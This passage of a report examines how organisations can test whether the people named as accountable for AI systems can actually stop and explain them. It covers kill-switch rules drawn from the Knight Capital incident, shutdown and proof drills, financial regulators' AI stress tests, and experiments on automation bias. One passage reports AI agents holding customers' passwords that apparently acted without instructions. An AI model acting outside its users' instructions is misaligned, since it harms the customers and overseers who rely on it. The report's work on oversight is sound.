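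Some steps caused more of the delay than others, and detection was the first to fail. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails about the error to a group of staff. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

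Knight then responded without any procedure for handling serious incidents. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the faulty old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

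A contact drill might well have gone smoothly at Knight, since senior people were already watching. A shutdown drill would have forced the firm to settle who could disconnect the router and on what evidence. If somebody had disconnected it after ten minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $100 million. This figure is rough because the losses did not build up evenly and depended on how Knight later disposed of the shares. The SEC also points out that a second technician could have prevented the whole event by checking the installation.

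In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification of its controls that US rules require, after eight senior employees had signed certifications of their own. The wording was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls met the rule.

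The larger problem was the assessment behind the signature. Knight initially did little more than list its existing controls and confirm that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, so the chief executive could sincerely vouch for a system that had no means of stopping its own runaway orders. In auditing terms, Knight had done something like an operating test of its controls without an adequate design test.

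### Rules for stopping trading algorithms

Knight broke a US rule that was less than two years old. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires that, at least once a year, a broker review the effectiveness of its controls and document the review, and that its chief executive certify that the controls comply. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm lost in the incident.

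European and UK regulators put more emphasis on the stop itself.

| Regime | Means of stopping | What the firm must test or review | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits | Effectiveness of the controls, every year | The chief executive certifies compliance |
| EU regulation 2017/589 | Power to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Systems, governance and continuity plans every year; emergency contact procedures periodically | Senior management approves a validation report |
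| PRA expectations | Manual and automated kill switches with an assigned owner | Whether the switches work, and how quickly, from time to time | The board or its risk committee approves the governance framework |

Several details of the rules for algorithmic trading would transfer well to AI. Under the EU regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, a firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. If an algorithm repeats an action more than a set number of times, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The time to stop then no longer includes the first three steps, and a person is still accountable for the restart. The PRA also expects the kill-switch procedure to specify who may restart trading.

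An executive's sign-off is worth more if it rests on a test. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, asks firms whether they test their controls and how they use the test for the chief executive's certification. A company that makes an executive sign off on an AI system could attach the times from its latest drill to the form.

Detailed rules have not made ownership clear at every firm. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and their self-assessments were generally better than those in the regulator's 2018 review. But some firms had not properly defined or documented who owned the controls. Some inventories did not specify who could operate the algorithms they listed,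 and some policies were out of date.

The FCA did not publish how often the ten firms tested their kill switches or how long a stop took. Its review relied on self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. In a later response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA disclosed that it had required attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved. The EU markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing to national supervisors because their practices had diverged in areas including governance and testing.

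The trading rules are a good model for what to require, but there is little public evidence on whether the people they make responsible can stop an algorithm in time. Anyone who wants that evidence about AI will have to ask how long shutdowns took in drills and which attempts failed. OpenAI has promised safety drills, for example, but confirmation that a drill took place would not show how long it took to stop a model.

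### Stopping a live service safely

A drill can cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent. In October 2011, ten months before its major trading loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The EU regulation guards against this by requiring firms to run their annual stress tests of trading systems without affecting live trading.

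Shutting down a service can also do harm even when everything goes to plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the idea that people can simply switch off a dangerous system: that they can identify the danger in time, that it is confined to components they can reach, and that stopping it will not create an even greater hazard. The last assumption can fail for systems far less dangerous than those the paper discusses. If a hospital suspends the tool that ranks its emergency patients for a drill and has no other way to rank them, the drill may delay someone's treatment.

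The usual solution is to stop the service in stages. The bank first rehearses on a copy, using old complaints, until staff know the steps. It then suspends the live model for a tenth of incoming complaints for half an hour. If 200 complaints arrive each hour, ten of them go to human sorters. This is enough to reveal the missing permission that delayed the earlier drill, with almost no effect on customers. Before the drill starts, the bank names someone who can call it off and labels the dummy complaints so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

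Sorting ten complaints does not test whether people could take over the whole job. If each complaint takes two minutes, one person can sort 30 an hour, and a full stop would need seven people. Without stopping the system, the bank can check whether it could find seven trained sorters on a Sunday. If it could not, the head of complaints might hesitate to use her formal authority to stop the system, because complaints would pile up. The final stage is then a short full stop at a quiet hour, with the sorters already at their desks.

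Partial stops are useful in real incidents too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the response should match the severity of the incident. Besides kill switches, it lists rate limits on automated decisions and mandatory human checkpoints. The bank could send every complaint that mentions violence to a person and let the model sort the rest. The EU regulation's "any or all" wording allows trading firms a similar choice.

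However, partial measures work only if someone knows which part is at fault. Knight's staff were wrong about this when they removed the new code from the healthy servers. The bank's filter would likewise miss a frightened customer who never uses the word "violence". While the cause is unknown, a full stop is usually better if the fallback works, and a drill can test whether it does. The drill should also include the restart, since a team that cannot bring a service back safely will be slow to stop it the next time.

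### The proof drill

After a model is stopped, the accountable person still has to explain what happened. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review by technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a test of whether the records would support an explanation. In a proof drill, a team from several departments has a set time to compile an evidence packet for one recent case.

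His example closely resembles the bank. A firm uses an AI tool to route and prioritise customer complaints, some of them about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority, what information the system used, who checked it and what changed afterwards. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it has no timestamped record linking the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final routing. The reviewer must therefore rely on inference and on what people say.

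Bouzoukas divides the packet into four parts. The bank might try to assemble them for a customer who reported that a stranger had followed her home from a branch.

| Part of the packet | What it must contain | What the bank finds |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | The input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all timestamped | The complaint arrived at 09:14 on Tuesday and the model sent it to general service. A clerk moved it to the safety queue at 16:40 on Thursday |
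| System in force | The model version, its instructions and key settings, and the approval of any material change | The supplier updated the model "early that week". Nobody at the bank can say which version ran on Tuesday morning |
| Chain of reliance | The inputs that materially shaped the outcome, and where they came from | The bank has the text of the complaint. It cannot tell whether the model also received the note on the customer's account |
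| Accountability and learning record | The named owner, the checks made, a snapshot of monitoring, and the reasons for later changes | The head of complaints is the owner. The weekly accuracy report does not separate safety complaints from the rest |

The bank can establish what happened to this complaint but not why. A model update by the supplier might have caused the outcome if it was made on Monday night, but not if it was made on Wednesday. The remedy is for the supplier to send the version number and settings with every output, and for the bank to keep them.

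Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour window as a starting point for some workflows, but says the right length depends on risk and context. The clock should start when the reviewer asks for the case, not when the team first meets. A missing record counts as a gap even if someone remembers what it would have said. In his view, a failed drill does not prove wrongdoing, but the organisation should respond by assigning someone to fix the gap and then repeating the drill.

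To keep the work manageable, he would apply the drill only where a model's output changes a consequential step, such as a complaint's priority. Organisations can redact sensitive data or control access to it, as long as the reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. Both limits matter at the bank, where a full file on a safety complaint might contain the address a violent person is looking for.

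A few additions would make the drill a better test of named accountability. The reviewer should choose the case at random, because a team that chooses its own will pick one with good records. The accountable person should then explain the decision from the packet alone to someone who did not help compile it. The reviewer should also sometimes pick a case close to the end of the period for which the organisation keeps records, because recent cases would not reveal whether the supplier deletes its logs too early.

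One case is also a small sample. If the bank could not reconstruct a fifth of its decisions, a single drill would still succeed 80% of the time. A complete packet lets a regulator or a board judge the accountable person's conduct, but it doesn't show that the conduct was good, since it may document a terrible decision.

### What mock recalls have found

The proof drill is a proposal, and Bouzoukas reports no trials of it. The nearest tests with published results come from food safety, where companies must be able to trace a contaminated product through the supply chain. In a mock recall, a company picks a product and sees how quickly it can find every batch. Inspectors can run a similar test by buying a product in a shop and asking each supplier for its records.

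In a study published in 2009, the HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, tested whether food products could be traced through the supply chain. Since 2005, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required certain food facilities to keep records of where products came from, who received them and who transported them. Investigators bought 40 products and could trace only five through every stage back to the farm or the border. For 31 others, ABC7's *Food tracing system may have gaps* reported, they could identify the facilities that had probably handled the products, and for four they could not identify the facilities at all. Of the 118 facilities in the test, 70 did not meet the record-keeping requirements, and a quarter of managers did not know the requirements existed.

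A Norwegian study simulated recalls of 30 products from five food sectors and could trace 53% of them to their origin, a better but still poor result, according to *Food Recall System Effectiveness* (2017). Traceability may have improved since these studies, and food passes through more hands than most AI decisions do. But both studies, like a proof drill, tested whether an outsider who picks one item can follow it back through the records. In the US case, the law had required facilities to keep records for several years, and most of them still fell short.

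The FDA requires many facilities to have a written recall plan but does not require them to test it, according to the trade publication Food Industry Executive (2026). In the UK, the MHRA's *DMRC Guide to Defective Medicinal Products* (2026) makes the holder of a medicine's licence responsible for carrying out a recall effectively throughout the distribution chain. This makes clear who is accountable, but the holder is usually a company rather than an individual.

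Organisations that rehearse can make the test realistic with little extra effort. The USDA's *Mock Recall Case Study* describes a US school district that gave itself three hours to locate a batch of fresh produce. The district deliberately held the exercise during National School Lunch Week and started at eleven in the morning, when most of its schools were serving lunch. To avoid a scare, it told school officials beforehand that the food was safe and that this was only a drill, which removed some of the surprise.

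An AI regulator could use the inspectors' method almost unchanged. It could choose 40 decisions at 40 companies, give each company 72 hours to send the evidence packet, and publish how many packets arrived complete.

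## Simulations and stress tests in finance

In the UK, senior managers at banks answer personally to regulators for their part of the business, including any AI used there. Banks take part in cyber exercises and stress tests, which calculate whether a bank could survive an economic or market shock. The AI exercises that regulators and banks have described so far mainly test firms or whole markets rather than individual managers.

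### How UK rules make a manager answer for AI

DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires larger financial institutions to appoint senior managers who are personally accountable for particular functions or business areas. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they are accountable for. The statement need not mention AI, and Noon points out that a manager can become accountable for an AI system without any change to their job description.

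The regulators considered creating a separate AI responsibility but decided against it. Respondents to their 2022 discussion paper had said that the existing regime was sufficient, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23*. One advantage is that the person who answers for the AI also runs the business that uses it, so nobody can say "that is the AI person's job", as the recruitment firm FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* puts it. A specialist AI officer might take the blame for systems that other people control.

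The disadvantage is that several managers could be held accountable for the same system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention at many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, rather than on the head of the business area. At the hypothetical bank, the head of complaints is probably too junior to be a senior manager under the regime, so either the director of retail banking or the chief operating officer might answer to the regulator for her model. The bank can check whether they agree on who is accountable by asking each of them separately, as with the cards in its tabletop exercise.

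Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the regulator can hold a manager personally liable for an AI failure only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Reasonable steps are those one could expect of a person in that position. A manager with no records of oversight will still find it hard to answer the charge.

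Tests can supply some of those records. A director who times a shutdown, finds it too slow and has it fixed can show a specific step she took, but if she does nothing, the result becomes evidence against her. This gives cautious managers a reason to avoid tests. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by treating a failure to run any test as a failure to take reasonable steps.

### The dispute over stress tests

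On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The Committee concluded that the regulators and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It noted that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, and recommended that both start.

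The Committee also asked the FCA for practical guidance in two parts before the year was out. One part would explain what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and the other how much assurance regulators expect from senior managers when AI causes harm. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes the second part as how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee. In a third recommendation, the Committee asked the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under the oversight regime for critical suppliers. The law firm HFW notes that the Committee cannot impose any of these recommendations.

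The Committee wanted stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks and, separately, guidance to clarify what managers must do, but it did not ask anyone to test whether managers could do it.

The Bank of England replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis are valuable, and described three pieces of work.

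The Bank is analysing a range of plausible ways AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets. The results will inform its broader stress tests, including those covering the whole financial system. It is also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. The Bank and its counterparts abroad are using simulations to study when many AI trading agents might buy or sell at once (herding) and make a crisis worse.

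The letter supports the Bank's claim that it was not simply waiting, but the work does not amount to the tests the Committee requested. The scenario analysis informs the Bank's own thinking, and in April the Bank was still working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. Breeden gave no date for an AI-specific stress test of firms. At that point, the Bank saw no sign that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though it warned that risks could grow quickly. By October, supervisors at the Bank and the European Central Bank feared serious disruption sooner than they had expected and were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to unnamed sources in Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

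The work on herding addresses a danger that named accountability handles badly. Suppose ten funds each use an agent that sells heavily on one day in ten. All ten will sell together on one day in ten billion if the agents decide independently, but on one day in ten if they run on the same model and react identically. The market could then crash even if every fund's manager knew their own agent well, kept it within its limits and had a working kill switch. Testing managers individually would not reveal this danger, so regulators also need market-wide simulations.

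### The FCA's reply and its guidance

In its reply, which the Committee published on 16 April, the FCA pointed mostly to existing work. Regulation Tomorrow's summary lists the FCA's discussions with industry, a "Supercharged Sandbox" in which firms can experiment with AI, a 2024 document on how current rules apply, and the Mills Review, an FCA study of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s. The summary includes no commitment to AI-specific stress tests.

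David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, had already told the Committee's inquiry that senior managers should demonstrate that they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, and that this required no new senior manager role. The Mills Review later left the senior managers regime unchanged, though the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

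The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, about ten weeks before the Committee's deadline, and updated it on 1 December. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and testing services. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three main areas, along with operational resilience and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

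On 24 November, the FCA added a page of expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations.

The FCA therefore met the deadline, but lawyers disagree about how much the guidance clarifies. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said it did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Latham & Watkins thought firms could check their own practices against the examples, and advised them to have evidence ready because scrutiny will increase. Other lawyers expect enforcement too. The FCA has found failings in how more than 200 firms use AI, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

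Both views of the guidance can be right, because examples help a manager recognise a weak arrangement but don't by themselves specify how quickly she must be able to stop a model or how often she should check that she can. International guidance may eventually help. Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, sought comments in June on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers.

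### Exercises for AI cyberattacks

Most of the other exercises concern attacks. In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and authorities, has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Breeden, whose institution co-chairs the group, describes them as severe but plausible and says they are meant to support firms' own testing. A firm that wanted to use them to test a particular manager would have to add that test itself, for example by running the first hour of a scenario as an unannounced contact drill.

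In October 2026, finance ministers from the G7 group of large advanced economies approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, says the planned scenarios resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Exercises at this level are most useful for testing whether governments and regulators can coordinate. They are unlikely to involve individual managers, such as the person who runs one bank's payment system.

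The largest US banks are preparing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*. They have made plans to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large-scale attack. Regulators require banks to make such plans, so the plans do not necessarily mean that the banks think an attack is close. Several had also tested Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at hacking, to learn what they might face.

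Mills also describes a risk that involves no attacker. Some customers have given their passwords to AI agents, and some of the agents appear to have acted without instructions. The banks told Axios they had seen no rogue agents and no hack affecting customers' money, but one economist has suggested that agents could cause a bank run by moving their users' cash into accounts that pay more interest.

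| Exercise or plan | What it examines | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England scenario analysis | How AI could affect the economy and financial markets | The market |
| Bank of England trading simulations | Whether AI trading agents herd | The market |
| AI scenarios in UK cyber and operational tests (in preparation) | How firms and the financial system cope with disruption | Firms and the market |
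| UK industry group's two scenarios | Attacks that use new AI technologies | The firm that uses them |
| G7 tabletop exercises (planned) | AI cyberattacks on banks | The market, and probably the authorities |
| Large US banks' "day after" plans | Protecting accounts and keeping services running | The firm |

None of the published descriptions mentions scoring a named manager. Some firms may do so privately, and a cyber exercise could easily include it.

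### How a bank can pass while its manager learns nothing

Suppose the hypothetical bank joins a market-wide exercise based on the bank run. Customers' agents withdraw 1% of the bank's deposits every hour, and the bank has enough ready cash to pay out 15%. It plans to block automated logins after twelve hours but still let customers move money themselves. By then it will have lost 12% of deposits, so it passes.

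The twelve hours are an assumption. A drill might have shown that the warning takes nine hours to reach the director who can order the block, that she needs two hours to decide, and that staff need another five to carry out the order. The block would then start after sixteen hours, an hour after the cash ran out.

The exercise could not reveal this because it assumed what the director would decide. She may not have taken part, since the bank's finance team could have done the calculation and sent her a one-page summary saying the bank had passed. The results would give the regulator useful information about how much cash banks hold without showing the director whether she could do her job.

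The same thing can happen in a cyber exercise if a firm's security specialists decide for the director. The exercise tests her only if the warning has to reach her and she makes the decision herself.

Organisers of market-wide exercises could require each bank to use response times from a recent drill instead of times from its plan, so they wouldn't need to observe every manager at every bank. In this example, the bank would have had to enter sixteen hours and would have failed.

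According to FIN.'s *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group*, the group reported in its 2025 findings that sustained involvement by senior managers in exercises and testing "materially improves decision-making" in live incidents, along with communication and confidence. This view comes from firms' experience, and well-run firms may be better both at involving their managers and at handling incidents. Still, it is a good reason to include the accountable manager in exercises.

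### Doubts about the human in the loop

Many firms' main safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews an AI system's decisions before they take effect. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Their doubts are easy to understand. If an agent makes 10,000 payment decisions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the bank needs twelve full-time reviewers. If it hires fewer, they will have to rush or let some decisions through unchecked. An agent that trades in milliseconds leaves no time for review. Even where there is time, automation bias may lead reviewers to approve bad decisions.

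However, overall accountability can replace review only if the accountable person has another way to learn of errors. Reviewers are often the first to notice that a system is going wrong. A bank that removes them might save money, but its director might then learn of a fault days later. She would need automatic alerts, regular checks of random samples and limits on what the agent can do alone, and a test would have to show that she learns of faults in time.

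The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies have begun questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. Three of Anand and colleagues' sources said the questions include whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank would give a more useful answer by reporting how long a shutdown took in a recent drill than by simply saying yes.

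## Experiments on people held accountable for automated decisions

Naming someone to answer for an AI system is partly meant to make that person more careful. Researchers can test whether it does by telling only some participants that they will have to justify their decisions, then comparing how many of the machine's errors each group fails to catch. Accountability reduced errors in some experiments and made no difference in others. In one experiment, a review of how people used AI led them to reject good advice.

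### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

The best-known experiments come from a group that studied cockpit automation in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a typical task. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that signaled when they needed to act. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

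Out of 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unmentioned events (errors of omission), compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Almost a quarter followed all six.

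These students did not check the aid even though they doubted it. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also helped, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and the others to about 84.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added accountability to a task of this kind. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. People usually cite this result when they claim that accountability reduces automation bias.

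In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also answer for the safety of their flights every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. If so, naming an experienced manager as accountable might change her behaviour less than the student results suggest.

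In most of the early research, the experimenter was in the room as an authority figure. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested accountability without one. Forty people played a simulation with an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. The two groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. The study used eleven measures on only forty people, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Most such experiments are also short, as Wilkins points out, so nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, while an accountable person at a bank may hold the role for years.

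### What people answer for, and to whom

One explanation for the mixed results is that accountability comes in several forms. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the psychological research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It helps most when people know, before making a decision, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, because they then have to anticipate objections from any direction. If they know the audience's views, they can save effort by agreeing with them. People who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend what they have already done.

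Accountable managers usually know the people they answer to well. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information those people find acceptable, even when other information is more accurate. Within one advertising agency, research staff are likely to favour numbers because their supervisors do, while creative staff favour personal judgement.

The manager a reviewer answers to may want her to follow the AI's advice. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from AI advice, even when those people worked harder and reached a better decision. A reviewer with such a manager has good reason to approve whatever the AI recommends, so making her more accountable to that manager would probably increase automation bias.

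Process accountability requires a reviewer to explain how she reached a decision, while outcome accountability makes her answer for how it turned out. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability as a way to encourage careful thought. Outcomes are also a poor guide to care when errors are rare, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will nearly always be right.

Process accountability also has weaknesses, since staff may follow every step of a procedure without thinking. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* adds that the experiments overlook what a demand for accountability implies about the relationship between evaluator and employee. For example, staff who must log every click may conclude that their employer does not trust them.

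Most policies describe named accountability as accountability for outcomes. But the UK rule for senior managers in finance is largely about process, since it depends on whether a manager took reasonable steps.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 after each one, and could revise the diagnosis if the AI disagreed. The groups differed only in how the researchers allocated responsibility.

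| Group | Allocation of responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None stated | 59.2% |
| Full | The doctor bears all of it | 59.6% |
| Equal | The doctor and the AI side share it equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | Cues about responsibility appear when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference. But with only 24 doctors in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit or a harm. The drop in the equal group was not statistically significant, though these doctors' confidence predicted whether they were right significantly less well.

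The dynamic group's gain of 12.5 points was significant, with an interval from 4 to 21. This suggests that a well-timed reminder works better than a statement people read once at the start. No group saw a plain "check again" at the same moments, so the timing may have mattered more than the mention of responsibility. The cues cannot help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because they don't disagree. Liu and Wu warn that doctors might ignore the cues over time.

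*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants in all. In the first, about 200 people reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained planted errors, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. The researchers told one group to verify everything thoroughly, justify its decisions and submit the posts to a manager. The other group had to make only basic checks, and its posts would go straight to the client.

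Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency, meaning a failure to check the AI's output. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts. But feeling less accountable had no significant direct effect on accepting them. When this direct effect is combined with the effect through complacency, feeling less accountable slightly raises acceptance of one false post and slightly lowers acceptance of the other. The analysis also appears to use how accountable people felt instead of the group they were assigned to. This loses much of the benefit of random assignment, since careful people may both feel more accountable and check more.

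Another of their experiments compared process and outcome accountability, and its result does not fit easily with the older research. About 240 people handled a warranty claim using a faulty AI-written letter. Complacent people were more inclined to go along with the error when the company judged them on following its procedures, but not when it judged them on results. People who expect to be judged on procedure may feel they have done their job once they complete the steps.

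Accountability can also make people reject good advice. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people to classify 50 blurred images. After each answer they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone knew the experiment would end with a short video call to reveal whether they had won a $5 accuracy bonus. Half also knew that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare them with the average participant.

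The people who expected this review followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They gave up some of their chance of a bonus to avoid looking dependent on AI to a stranger. The caller was reviewing how much they used AI, not whether they were right, so the experiment does not show that answering for accuracy would have the same effect. It does show the danger of judging reviewers by how often they overrule the AI. If a bank treats frequent agreement with the AI as a sign of laziness, its reviewers can agree less often by overruling sound recommendations.

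Paying for accuracy had a better effect in three studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which people received wrong advice from an AI. Without payment, people with access to the AI answered more questions but got only 27.5% right, about a third of the rate for people without it. Those offered money for accuracy relied on the AI less and overrode it more often, so they could use their own judgement when they had a reason to. However, a bonus differs from accountability because nobody asks the person to explain anything.

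The publicly registered trial *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* varies accountability for AI errors separately from trust in the AI, which would help distinguish their effects. It runs until December 2027.

### Time pressure and workload

Even a reviewer who wants to check an AI's output may not have time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but they were worse, because experts in a hurry relied more on the AI and ended up further from the truth. More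 experienced experts relied on it less.

In an experiment with 279 people, Le and Kunz varied workload and task complexity. Feeling less accountable clearly predicted complacency only when the task was complex and the workload heavy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took a little extra work.

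*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as a simple inequality. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. A bank with too few reviewers for its agent's payment decisions fails this condition, whoever is accountable.

The paper supports its argument with evidence from patent offices. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The examiners are professionals doing their normal work, so this finding is more persuasive than another online experiment would be, although it concerns review in general and not AI.

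### How a seeded-error test works

An organisation can use the same method as these researchers to test its own reviewers, by planting known errors among their cases and counting how many they catch. Airports have done this for years, because real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener could go a whole career without seeing one, and nobody could tell from the results whether the screener was any good. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system many airports use, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener flags it or lets it through, and then learns that it was fake.

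Regulators in many countries require the system, and airports use it to keep screeners alert and to identify those who miss too many threats. Its weakness is that some of the projected images are unrealistic, with visual flaws or implausible situations, so a screener might learn to spot the fakes without getting better at spotting weapons.

A bank could run a similar test on the staff who check its complaint-sorting model.

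1. The auditor writes invented complaints that resemble known failures, each with a wrong queue assigned by the model. Two experts agree beforehand on the right queue for each one.
2. Software mixes them at random into the normal work, spread across busy and quiet hours. The reviewer cannot tell them from real complaints.
3. The reviewer works at the usual pace. The software holds every decision on a planted case so that nothing happens as a result.
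4. The auditor counts the planted errors the reviewer caught, and also the correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overruled.
5. The reviewer sees the results, including the cases they missed.

The planted errors should include missing information as well as wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions from the papers. Human reviewers may miss different errors, but a complaint with its most alarming sentence removed is probably harder to catch than one with an obviously wrong label.

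A test of people must measure false alarms, which Litvak did not do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that testers should always measure both whether reviewers catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Twenty errors in a thousand cases

Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors in a batch of 1,000 complaints, and one reviewer checks them all over several days.

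| | Flagged as wrong | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Ordinary complaints | 49 | 931 | 980 |

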